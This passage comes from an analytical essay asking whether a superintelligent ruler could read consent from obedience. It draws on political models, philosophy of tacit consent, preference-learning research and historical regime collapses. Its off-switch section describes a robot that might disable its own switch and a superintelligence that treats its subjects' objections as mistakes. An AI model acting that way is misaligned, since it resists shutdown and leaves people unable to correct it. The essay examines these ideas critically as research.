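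Trends are no easier to interpret. If open dissent falls from 2% to 1%, the number of opponents may have halved, or half the population may have been opposed throughout while the share of opponents hiding their views rose from 96% to 98%. Przeworski makes the same point about protest. Unrest in Paris clearly shows that people do not accept the government as representing them, but an observer cannot tell from calm in Beijing whether people there do.

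### What the ruler does with weak evidence

The ruler in Gehlbach and colleagues' model still has to decide whether to mobilize. Repression makes this decision less informed, and it also makes mobilizing cheaper because a repressive regime already has security forces on its payroll. In an invented example, holding power is worth 1 and a number *r* from 0 to 1 measures repression. The concealment rate is *r*, and mobilizing reduces the ruler's payoff by 1 − *r*. The ruler has a 30% chance of being popular. A challenge reduces the opposition's payoff by 0.4, so the opposition stays home only if it thinks the ruler is at least 60% likely to be popular.

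After a show of discontent, everyone knows the ruler is unpopular, so it mobilizes and nobody challenges it. After a show of support, the outcome depends on *r*:

| Repression *r* | What happens after a show of support |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.29 | The opposition believes the applause and stays at home. The ruler doesn't need to mobilize. |
| 0.29 to 0.47 | The opposition doubts the applause and challenges. The ruler gambles that the applause is real and doesn't mobilize. |
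| Above 0.47 | Neither side trusts the applause. The ruler mobilizes, and the opposition stays at home. |

The cutoffs depend on the invented numbers, but the three levels of repression come from the paper. The ruler can fall only at the middle level, which exists only if the ruler was fairly unlikely to be popular in the first place. At *r* = 0.4, for example, an applauded ruler has a 52% chance of being popular and loses power in the other 48% of cases. Mobilizing would save it, but at a cost of 0.6 the ruler prefers the risk. In the model, then, a ruler can fall after a show of support even though it knew that the applause was doubtful.

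Part of this ruler's problem is that the opposition doesn't believe the applause either. A semicompetitive election can help, in which the ruler lets some opponents run and some observers watch but controls which candidates appear and where the observers go. At *r* = 0.4, the ruler does best with an election that it always wins if it is popular and wins 71% of the time if it is not. A victory then raises the probability that the ruler is popular from 52% to 60%, just enough to keep the opposition at home. This election raises the ruler's chance of survival after a show of support from 52% to 86%.

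A victory in such an election is therefore evidence of popularity, but the ruler has made that evidence only as strong as it must be to deter a challenge. A more repressive ruler has to hold a more honest election to be believed. At *r* = 0.6, an unpopular ruler would win only 48% of the time under this design. But mobilizing is easy enough at that point that the ruler may not want to risk a vote, and at *r* = 0.7 it would skip the election and mobilize. Gehlbach and colleagues note that this fits how rare such elections appear to be in highly repressive states.

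Managed elections can also lead a ruler to choose more repression. Suppose the ruler in the example can pick any *r* up to 0.6. Without elections, it does best at 0.29, where the opposition still believes the applause. With elections, it does best at 0.5, because a victory can be credible when the applause no longer is. The abstract of the journal version (2026) emphasizes this result. The result reverses if repression is easy enough to build that the maximum is 0.66. The ruler would then choose 0.66 without elections and 0.5 with them.

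If nothing limits repression, the ruler in the model chooses as much of it as possible, whether or not it can hold elections. Mobilizing then takes almost no resources and always works. At that level of repression, applause is also worthless as evidence of support. So a ruler that cared only about keeping power would, if it could, choose the conditions under which it learned least from its subjects' praise.

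### When the ruler no longer needs the truth

The model's payoffs can be used to calculate how much a ruler would gain from knowing whether it is popular. A ruler that always mobilizes does so unnecessarily when it is popular. Knowing the truth would let it avoid this, so the information is worth the probability that the ruler is popular multiplied by the amount mobilizing reduces its payoff. If the probability is 30% and the reduction is 0.5, the information is worth 0.15, or 15% of the value of holding power. If the reduction is 0.01, it is worth 0.3%. This calculation is an inference from the paper's equations.

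Better tools of control also weaken the dilemma in other versions of the theory. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a government that limits its censorship to stay informed. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, a conference paper by Gehlbach and Luo (2022), considers a dictator who can adjust punishments to produce any level of self-censorship. The dilemma then disappears, because citizens behave as the dictator wants in exactly the cases where the dictator is badly informed.

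Human rulers have therefore had a selfish reason to allow some criticism. A superintelligence that could stop any challenge with almost no effort would lack that reason, because it could misjudge public opinion for a century and remain in power. Its claim to rule by consent would still depend on what people really thought, but the model doesn't include legitimacy, and a ruler that gave legitimacy no weight would have nothing to gain by finding out. Such a ruler would investigate public opinion only if it cared about the answer.

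A defender of the superintelligence could object that the model uses one number to set both how hard it is to stop a challenge and how often people conceal their views. An AI agent's 2026 replication, *[Replication] Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, confirmed the paper's mathematics and identified this link as its main simplifying choice. A superintelligence might be able to crush any revolt and yet be so widely trusted that few people hid their views from it, so the power to suppress a challenge does not by itself make *q* high. The superintelligence might also have other sources of information. According to the replication, an online appendix to the published article gives the ruler a private signal of its popularity, and the results approach those of the basic model as that signal becomes less informative. But a ruler that relied on people's trust to keep *q* low would need evidence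 of that trust, and people's statements that they trusted it could be as insincere as any other show of support.

### Quiet streets and hidden repression

A ruler might also point to how rarely it has to use force as evidence of support. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this proves little. In its model, activists decide whether to organize. If they do, the government can give in, repress them openly, or repress them secretly at an extra cost. The public sees concessions and open repression but cannot distinguish secret repression from an absence of activists. It then decides whether to protest, and a protest can succeed only if activists have organized and the government has not given in.

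Open repression is risky for the government because it alerts the public that a movement exists. If secret repression becomes easier, the government hides some repression that it would have carried out openly and represses some people to whom it would have made concessions. In an invented example, a government faces 100 groups of activists. It represses 40 openly and 20 secretly, and gives in to the other 40. After secrecy becomes easier, it represses 25 openly and 50 secretly, and gives in to 25. Visible repression falls from 40 groups to 25, while total repression rises from 60 to 75. Titova and colleagues' simulations produce the same pattern.

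One study compared hidden and visible repression in Brazil under military rule from 1964 to 1979. It measured hidden repression by yearly counts of political killings, which the regime concealed and a truth commission documented decades later. Its measure of visible repression was the share of reviewed books by Brazilian authors that censors banned. The correlation was −0.45, so years with more killings tended to have less book censorship. This is suggestive, but it rests on 16 years of data, and the regime may have had other reasons to ban more books in some years than in others.

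Secret repression also misleads citizens about one another. Suppose activists organize half the time, and the government secretly represses half of those who do. People who hear no news should then lower their estimate of the chance of an organized movement from one in two to one in three. In Kuran's terms, they now expect less opposition, so each has more reason to stay silent, which adds to the quiet that the repression caused.

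Even a government that hid nothing could look more tolerant than it was, because the threat of repression stops some people from organizing. Titova and colleagues therefore propose an index, from 0 to 1, that counts activists whom the government deters as well as those it represses. If fear keeps everyone from organizing, the index is 1 even though the government arrests nobody.

They estimated the index for Russia from 2020 to 2025. The share of days with reported state violence against civilians tended to rise over the period but stayed below half. The index remained close to 1 throughout, which suggests that the earlier, apparently milder years had involved more hidden repression. But the formula makes a high score hard to avoid. It is

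1 − *v*(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *a*),

where *v* is the probability of visible repression, and *a* and *b* are public approval of the opposition before and after people see it. If approval falls from 30% to 28% and there is visible repression on 40% of days, the index is 0.99. If there is no visible repression at all, it is 1. A peaceful country with a contented population would get the same score as one where the government hid everything, unless researchers already had grounds to think that the model did not describe it. The approval figures also come from a polling organization with ties to the Russian government, and Titova and colleagues present the estimates only as a proof of concept.

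Their theoretical argument does not depend on the Russian numbers, and it applies differently to a ruler than to an outside observer. A superintelligence would know how many people it had secretly arrested, but it could not tell from those records how many others had thought about organizing and stayed home because they expected to be arrested.

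## Compliance when people cannot refuse

Some people don't hide their views but obey because they cannot refuse, like a woman whose ruler deducts tax from her wages. Knowing how often people hide their views would not help a ruler interpret this kind of obedience. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether it can amount to consent. Machine learning researchers have met the same problem in algorithms that infer what people want from their behavior, and have shown mathematically how large the mistake can be.

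### Staying on board

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke argued that people tacitly consent to obey a country's laws by being there, but only for as long as they stay or own land there. He thought that, like guests staying with a family for a while, they must follow the rules but don't become members of the society without an express promise. A landowner who has consented only tacitly can give up the land and join another commonwealth, or start a new one in some empty part of the world. The landowner could not leave in this way if a superintelligence governed every country.

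David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that many people cannot refuse a ruler's authority by leaving the country. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to emigrate. Hume compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. The man's staying on the ship does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. Hume also noted that some rulers prohibited people from leaving. Under the emperor Tiberius, a Roman knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians counted as a crime, and an old Muscovite law banned travel under pain of death.

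Hume argued that a person can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe obedience to the government they were born under, so they don't see staying as a decision about its authority, even if they could easily afford to leave.

He also describes a usurper who banishes the lawful king and keeps such strict discipline for ten or twelve years that nobody rebels or even complains, although the people hate him. The king then returns with a foreign army, and the people welcome him with joy. If living quietly under a ruler is tacit consent, the people gave the same consent to both men. Someone who knew only that they had obeyed could not tell which ruler they wanted.

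Hume thought people owed obedience whether or not they had consented, because society could not survive without obedience. A superintelligence could defend its rule in the same way, but it would then have to give up the claim that its subjects had authorized that rule.

### When silence is consent

Silence sometimes expresses consent. In an example from Simmons, the chairman of a company's board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and by staying silent the members agree to come on Tuesday. Simmons says this works because they know that the chairman is asking for their consent, they have time to object and know how, and they know when that time is up. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector.

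Under the last two conditions, silence at a board meeting is not consent if members could object only by doing a perfect back handspring, or if the chairman is also the local magistrate and always has objectors dismissed and jailed. But Simmons does not require objecting to be free of all difficulty or risk. A member who keeps quiet out of nervousness, or for fear that the chairman won't offer a lift to the station, has still consented.

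A superintelligence could meet the conditions about knowledge and time by announcing that anyone who does not object by a certain date will have accepted its rule. The other two would be harder to meet if the only way to object were to leave. The philosopher Joseph Tussman argued that a formal choice between staying and emigrating would be enough, because an unpleasant alternative doesn't make a choice involuntary. Simmons replies that a prisoner who could get out by stabbing himself badly enough to need a hospital does not freely choose to stay in prison. A government could help poor people emigrate, but they could not take their home, family and friends with them. Simmons suspects that this loss is so bad that no such procedure could turn residence into consent.

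Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends the older view that people consent to a state's authority by living in its territory. He describes a port terminal in Barbados where a sign said that anyone who entered consented to a search. He walked in to reach the town and did not intend to consent to anything, but he argues that he consented anyway because he knew about the condition and entered voluntarily. In his view, educated adults know that they come under a foreign country's authority when they enter it, so they ought to realize that the same is true when they stay in their own.

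Puryear argues that people can stay voluntarily even if they cannot leave, using another of Locke's examples. A man wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see, and stays because he wants to. Puryear thinks most residents of liberal democracies are like this man, and guesses that fewer than 10% of people in the United States stay only because they can't leave. He makes an exception for people whose wish to stay comes from brainwashing or similar manipulation.

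Puryear may be right about when staying is voluntary, but this would not help a ruler that had to infer consent from behavior. A man in a locked room stays whether or not he wants to leave. The ruler would need to know what he wanted before it could count his staying as consent, so his staying could not be its evidence of what he wanted. Puryear also notes that he claims only that most residents willingly remain in their country, which is different from willingly accepting the state's authority. A woman might willingly stay in a town she loves while detesting the government that runs it.

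Other philosophers judge consent by whether people object, not by whether they leave. Di Nucci argues in *Consent ain't anything* that a lack of dissent is enough for consent as long as people have access to dissent. On this view, bank customers who never read the new terms of their accounts have consented to them because they could have objected, even though they have no opinion about them. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, proposes defining tacit consent to a government as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. This definition would suit a ruler of the whole world better than Locke's, since people can object even if they have nowhere else to go. But whether their silence showed consent would still depend on how easy and safe it was to object.

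### How algorithms learn from choices

A social network can infer what its users like from what they click on. Algorithms that do this often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with some random mistakes, and work backward from choices to preferences. This requires data on which options each person had.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is plain, cheaper and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

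In the model, the probability that a person chooses option *c* is

exp(*β* × *r*(*c*)) / sum of exp(*β* × *r*(*c′*)) over every option *c′* in the choice set.

Here *r*(*c*) is how much option *c* is worth to the person, and *β* measures how reliably they pick the best option. They choose at random if *β* is zero and almost always pick the best option if it is very large. The learner calculates this probability for each set of preferences the person might have, multiplies it by the prior probability of those preferences, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The sum in the formula includes the options the person turned down, so if the learner's list of those options is wrong, it will misjudge what the choice reveals.

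Freedman and colleagues classified the possible errors by whether the person's best option was really available to them, and by whether the learner's list of options left out real ones, included unavailable ones, or did both. They simulated a person who demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava. A simulated robot inferred from the route how much the person minded lava and long journeys, then planned its own route. The table gives the average regret in 24 runs for each class of error, where regret is how much worse the robot's route was than if it had known the person's real options.

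| Class | Was the best option really available? | The learner's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds imaginary options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | 0.00 |
| B2 | No | Adds imaginary options | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list of options often did no harm. In class A2 it helped slightly on average. But regret in class B3 reached 24.7 in one run. Only in this class can the person's choice be the worst option on the learner's list, which leads the learner to conclude the opposite of the truth.

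In one example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of the person's options included that route and several better ones, but left out the worse route the person had rejected. The chosen route was the longest on the list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. The grids were small and artificial, and the choice sets were mostly random, so the results don't show how often such errors happen in real life.

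### Obedience when the alternative is ruin

The same formula shows how badly a ruler could misread obedience. Suppose the ruler orders a shopkeeper to join an official trade association. Obeying is worth 1 to a shopkeeper who approves of the ruler and −1 to one who opposes the ruler. Refusing would be worth 0 if it had no consequences, but this ruler ruins anyone who refuses, so refusing is worth −10. The learner starts with a 50% probability that the shopkeeper approves, and *β* is 2.

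The shopkeeper obeys. If the learner assumes that refusing carried no penalty, it calculates that a supporter would have obeyed with a probability of 88% and an opponent with 12%, so the probability it assigns to approval rises from 50% to 88%. If the learner correctly assumes that refusing meant ruin, it calculates that almost everyone would have obeyed, so that probability rises by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

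The first learner's mistake grows with each such order the shopkeeper obeys. After three orders, it assigns a 99.8% probability to approval. After ten, it puts the odds of approval at about 485 million to one. The learner that accounts for the ruin still assigns 50%.

If the shopkeeper is an opponent, the learner faces the worst case that Freedman and colleagues describe. Its list of options includes a free refusal, which the shopkeeper would have preferred but did not have, and omits ruin, the one option worse than obeying. Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should generally err toward longer lists, but here the learner has to remove the free refusal. Adding ruin would leave the estimate at 88%, because hardly anyone would choose ruin if they could refuse for free.

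The penalty doesn't have to be ruinous to have this effect:

| Cost of refusing | Chance that a supporter obeys | Chance that an opponent obeys | Estimated approval after obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 50.4% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 50.0% |

The opponent loses 1 by obeying, so a penalty of 3 makes obedience almost useless as evidence of what people think. An ordinary fine might be that large, yet on Millum's account it could be too mild to invalidate people's agreement.

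### Options as people see them

A superintelligence would know its own penalties and could put them in the formula. But people choose between the options they believe they have. Suppose the ruler has decided never to punish refusal, but the shopkeeper doesn't believe this. The ruler's records would list no penalty for refusing, yet the shopkeeper would obey as if refusing meant ruin. A kind ruler could therefore make the same mistake as the first learner, because it would use the actual penalty instead of the one the shopkeeper feared.

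Researchers have built models that allow for false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who takes the long way round to a vegetarian café. They may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt them on the shorter route, or they may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The paper's algorithm estimates beliefs and preferences together, and when a few actions fit several explanations, it keeps all of them with a probability for each. Applied to the shopkeeper, such a method would show that obedience could mean either approval or fear. That result would reflect the uncertainty better than 88% does, but the ruler still would not know which explanation was true.

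Accurate predictions of behavior would not settle whether people consent either. Evans and colleagues point out that a model can accurately predict that someone will smoke every day and still fail to capture that the person wants to quit. Similarly, a ruler could predict almost perfectly who will obey an order without knowing why they obey.

A careful learner might notice a discrepancy. The formula implies that if people were free to refuse, even supporters would refuse about 12 orders in every hundred by mistake, but the ruler would see no refusals. The learner could explain this by raising *β*, which means assuming that people make fewer mistakes than it first thought. It would then treat each act of obedience as even stronger evidence of approval.

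Freedman and colleagues note that a robot can easily detect that its list of a person's options is wrong when the person chooses something not on it, and that the robot should then fall back on some safe course of action. A shopkeeper who accepted ruin would expose the error this way, but one who obeys never does, because obedience is on both the real list and the imagined one.

### The off switch

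In some models, a machine treats people's decision not to stop it as evidence that they like what it is doing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan worth *U* to the human. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off, which is worth 0.

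Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 1 and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.2 on average. If the human presses the switch exactly when the plan is bad, waiting avoids the loss and is worth 0.6 on average, so the robot has a reason to leave its switch working. If the human doesn't press it, the robot can be certain that the plan is good.

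This reasoning depends on the human choosing according to the value of the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this feature of the model crucial, and show that a robot has nothing to gain from waiting if the human's decision is unrelated to *U*. When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

*σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*.

*R* is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value, and *C* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human presses the switch at random, *R* is zero and waiting only risks losing a good plan. If the human cannot reach the switch, both *R* and *C* are zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. In the numerical example, it should remain 60% confident no matter how long the human leaves it running.

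Fear of punishment has much the same effect. In the original game, the human loses nothing by pressing the switch. If the robot's owner expects a punishment worth −3 for pressing it, a rational owner will leave the robot running unless the plan is worth less than −3. Leaving it running then shows only that the owner considers the plan no worse than the punishment. A robot that did not account for the punishment would become certain that its plan was good, even if the owner hated it. This extension is an inference from the model, but it follows the same logic as the shopkeeper's obedience.

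The model also implies that a robot that is certain about what people want has reason to defer to them only if they are perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it well. A superintelligence that was sure it understood its subjects could think of all of them as toddlers and treat their objections as mistakes.

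Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) replaces the bell curve and the simple model of human error, which it calls unrealistic, with arbitrary beliefs and patterns of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot information about their preferences, which the robot uses to estimate the value of its plan. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about its estimate. But someone who is afraid to press a switch can be fully rational, so a robot also needs to be uncertain about what they would risk by pressing it.

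In the original game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it could from those sources, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence that monitored its subjects would have many such sources.

They also suggest that the human in the game could stand for the whole human race. Unlike a single person, a population has to act together to press a switch. Suppose that a superintelligence's switch works only if 30% of its subjects press it on the same day, and that everyone can see who pressed it. In Kuran's model, opponents who expect few others to join them would not press the switch, even if the ruler itself had promised not to punish anyone. The ruler could stay in power even though most people wanted it gone and everyone could reach a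 working switch.

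## Regimes that looked popular and fell

Several governments have collapsed soon after well-informed people judged them secure. If their subjects had been hiding opposition, these collapses are evidence that a ruler can badly misread compliance. But governments also fall because an ally deserts them, officials give up or soldiers stop fighting, and any of these can happen when the public has hidden nothing.

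### Iran before 1979

In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran for good, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability and his position as very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but according to Kuran, the study treated them as minor disturbances that the police could handle. Britain, China, Turkey and Pakistan supported the Shah almost to the end, and the Soviet Union did not withdraw its support until his last few weeks in power.

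People closer to events also failed to foresee the Iranian Revolution. In May 1978 the Empress Farah reportedly had to ask who Khomeini was. In June the Shah and the leaders of Iran's pro-Soviet communist party still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Khomeini publicly predicted that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would put down the uprising. In December, a month before the Shah left Iran, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

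Kuran's evidence that Iranians had been hiding their views consists mostly of anecdotes about the elite. Senior officials criticized the lavish celebration of 2,500 years of monarchy, but only among family and close friends. Ayatollah Beheshti and other clerics who became powerful after the revolution were restrained in their criticism until just before it, and some had worked for organizations linked to the Shah's government.

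The CIA study is good evidence of surprise because the analysts who wrote it did not know what would happen. The stories of private resentment are weaker evidence because they were published after the revolution, when having disliked the Shah was an advantage. Surprise doesn't prove that people had hidden their opposition. Forecasters can miss a revolution because opinion changes quickly, or because they see protests and misjudge them, as the CIA did.

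The outcome also depended on how the Shah used his army of 700,000. He wavered over using force, and Kuran suggests this may have been partly because cancer treatment had impaired his judgment. Nasri adds in *When Encouragement Turns to Abandonment* that conflicting signals from Washington confused the Shah and divided his inner circle. A healthier or more ruthless ruler might have stayed in power despite the same public opinion, and historians would then have had less reason to ask what Iranians had privately thought of him.

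### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kramer writes in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that in the mid-1980s nobody expected Eastern Europe's communist governments to collapse peacefully before the decade was over. East Germans had particular reason to keep quiet, because the state had violently put down a revolt by half a million of them in June 1953. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were unheard of from then until the fall of 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on 13 consecutive Mondays. More than 300,000 turned out on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

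*Now out of Never* reports a survey that the Allensbach Institute conducted at Kuran's request in February and March 1990. It asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes, but not so fast, and 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them. Because people tend to exaggerate what they foresaw, the true share who were surprised was probably higher.

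The poll doesn't show why they were surprised. Some may not have known how many of their neighbors disliked the government. Others may have known but expected the state to shoot, as it had in 1953. Only the first group fits Kuran's account of people misled by one another's silence. The sociologist Opp, also using surveys from 1990, argues that the protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. This fits Kuran's theory less well, because people in his model ignore their own effect on the outcome when they decide whether to march.

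Romania is the best-known case in which applause was poor evidence of support. On December 21, 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a large crowd his government had assembled to support him. Crowds had cheered him at such rallies for years, and state television was carrying this one live. A few minutes into the speech, shouting and booing interrupted him, and viewers saw him falter before the broadcast cut out. He fled the city by helicopter the next day, and a firing squad executed him on December 25.

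It's unlikely that many people in that square came to dislike Ceaușescu during the speech, so the booing is strong evidence that earlier applause had been partly insincere. Nobody counted the people who booed, though, or knows how many of them had cheered at previous rallies. The revolution had already begun before the speech. Security forces had killed protesters in the city of Timișoara that week, and many Romanians had heard about it. They then learned from the broadcast that people in the capital were also willing to defy him.

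In *Uncivil Society*, Kotkin and Gross explain 1989 mainly by the failure of the ruling establishment, meaning the officials, police and officers who, with their families, made up about 5% to 7% of the population. Communist governments had borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods, could not repay the loans and borrowed more. Then the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev changed the rules they had relied on. Some gave up power, and those that refused became vulnerable to what Kotkin and Gross call political bank runs. In an ordinary bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and a bank that looked sound can close within days. Chirot's *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?* also points to economic failure, as the most visible cause but not the only one.

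Hungary fits this account well. It had few street protests in 1989, but many Communists had lost interest in preserving their own system, and some hoped to become property owners. The government's fall is therefore a poor measure of public anger.

The fall of Czechoslovakia's government is harder to explain without the public. At the beginning of 1989, the security service estimated that the country had no more than 500 active dissidents, including a core group of about 60. On November 19, 200,000 people gathered on Wenceslas Square in Prague, and eight days later about a million joined a general strike. Kotkin and Gross stress that the dissidents did not lead these crowds. But if the strikers opposed the government, police who took 500 as the size of the opposition would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 2,000.

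The size of the organized opposition did not predict where people would protest. Poland's independent trade union, Solidarity, once had 10 million members, but the large demonstrations of 1989 took place in Romania and East Germany, where the opposition was tiny. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, which draws on a 1990 survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, finds that no group organized the decisive gathering there on October 9.

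East Germans' quiet was poor evidence of consent whether Kuran or Kotkin and Gross are right. If Kuran is right, they were hiding their views, so their obedience was insincere. If Kotkin and Gross are right, they all knew that the government was unpopular but expected Soviet tanks to defend it, so they had no real option to refuse, like Hume's man on the ship.

Kotkin and Gross also describe rulers who knew little despite watching everyone. Loyal officials had incentives to send their superiors false reports, and informers were so common that members of the elite hesitated to socialize with each other. A superintelligence could avoid the false reports by collecting its own data, but people who knew it was watching would still be careful.

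### Approval in Bangladesh before the uprising of 2024

Observers of Iran and Eastern Europe had few trustworthy polls. In Bangladesh, the International Republican Institute, an American organization, ran a large survey with a published method 16 months before the government fell. Interviewers for its *National Survey of Bangladesh* (2023) questioned 5,000 adults in person in March and April 2023, choosing households from all 64 districts. The margin of error was 1.4 percentage points. In the survey, 30% said Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina was doing a very good job and 40% said a somewhat good one.

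Other answers were much less favorable, and several had worsened sharply:

| | Earlier survey | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Country is heading in the right direction | 76% (2019) | 44% |
| Economy is in good condition | 76% (2019) | 45% |
| Approve of the opposition's performance | 36% (2019) | 63% |
| Prime minister is doing a good job | 66% (2018) | 70% |

Hasina's rating apparently rose between 2018 and 2023 while confidence in the country fell sharply. Fear could produce this pattern, since complaining about prices is safer than complaining about the prime minister. But part of the rise comes from a change in how people answered. The 2018 question did not name her and 17% gave no opinion, while the 2023 question named her and only 1% gave no opinion. Among people who expressed an opinion, her approval fell from 79% to 70%.

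In the same survey, 45% said people in Bangladesh were somewhat or very afraid to express political opinions openly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New Bangladesh Survey* quotes a woman in a related focus group who feared she might be murdered for saying something political, but it concludes that Hasina remained popular and attributes this to her roads, bridges and other development projects. The state news agency BSS led with her approval rating in *Majority Bangladeshis think PM Hasina doing good job* (2023). The Dhaka Tribune opinion piece *Why Sheikh Hasina's approval rating remains high* (2023) reports that opposition supporters expressed shock at the rating, but calls it unsurprising.

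In July 2024, students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. Security forces killed hundreds of people, and the protests became a movement to remove the government. Hasina resigned and fled to India on August 5 as crowds marched on her residence.

The formula for the 97% survey gives a true approval rate of 50% if everyone who approved of Hasina said so and 40% of those who disapproved pretended to approve. If more than 40% pretended, most people disapproved of her. The 45% figure is the share of respondents who thought that people were afraid, so it doesn't measure how many of Hasina's opponents lied. Some frightened respondents may also have said that people felt free. More than half of the people approached gave no interview, and frightened people may have been less likely to give one.

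Perhaps respondents answered truthfully and opinion changed later. Sixteen months passed between the survey and Hasina's fall, and the killings in July would have turned many people against her. The 70% could also have remained accurate until August. Even in 2023, 30% openly said that she was doing a bad job, and 27% said they were likely to take part in a political protest. Either group amounts to tens of millions of adults, more than enough to fill the streets of the capital.

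After Hasina's fall, the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus led an interim government. The same pollster, the International Republican Institute, found that 69% of Bangladeshis thought he was doing a good job (*IRI Survey Shows Bangladeshis Overwhelmingly Approve of Yunus*). Since 70% had approved of Hasina, at least 39% would have approved of both leaders if nobody had changed their mind or misreported their views. Some people may have approved of both, and others may have changed their minds. But a ruler should be cautious about a 70% approval rating if a successor can expect almost the same rating.

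### Syria's official majorities

*Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), by the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, examines Syria under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled until 2000, when his son Bashar took over. It describes official praise so extravagant that hardly anyone could have believed it, including a claim that Assad was the country's leading pharmacist. Syrians behaved "as if" they revered him, carrying his portrait and repeating the slogans, but joked about the slogans in private. Wedeen argues that the government did not need them to believe the praise, because making them say absurd things in public reminded them that it could make them obey.

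On this account, the Syrian government never took the praise as a measure of affection, so it was not deceived as Ceaușescu may have been. Official election results seem to have served a similar purpose. They gave Bashar al-Assad 97.6% of the vote in 2007. A mass uprising began in 2011 and became a civil war, but he still officially won 88.7% in 2014 and 95.1% in 2021, by which time the war had driven about half the population from their homes. The later votes covered only the areas he controlled, but figures that changed so little during a revolt are almost useless as evidence of public opinion.

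Assad's government collapsed in December 2024. The rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham launched an offensive from northwestern Syria on November 27 and captured Damascus about ten days later. The army put up little effective resistance. In *The fall of Assad represents a revolution in the Middle East*, published the day the government fell, Menon (2024) observed that Assad's position had seemed to be strengthening. Assad controlled about 70% of the country, and the Arab League had readmitted Syria. Menon thought nobody had predicted the advance, perhaps not even the rebels' leader, and warned readers to expect theories that the collapse had been inevitable.

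In *The Epochal Collapse* (2026), Kabalan attributes the fall of Assad's government to events outside Syria. He argues that five crises wore it down between 2019 and 2024: the collapse of Lebanon's banks, American sanctions, the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine, and Israel's regional war after the Hamas attack of October 2023. These crises impoverished the state, deprived Assad of much of his support at home and abroad, and weakened the core of the army and security services, which had held together for more than a decade.

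Kabalan's explanation fits the order of events better than Kuran's theory does. Millions of Syrians had opposed Assad openly since 2011, and armed rebels rather than protesters took the capital. The soldiers' attitudes, however, did surprise everyone. Many had presumably displayed loyalty until the offensive reached them, and then would not fight for the government. Some may have felt no loyalty for years, while others may have lost theirs as their pay lost its value. Kabalan's reference to a domestic constituency that disappeared suggests that Assad's support had been partly real.

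Of the causes Kabalan lists, the pandemic affected every government in the world, and American sanctions have weakened others that are still in power. He argues that the crises interacted, which is plausible, but an analyst with the same list in November 2024 could just as easily have predicted that Assad would survive. This weakness is common in explanations written after a collapse.

### Visible discontent in Iran in 2026

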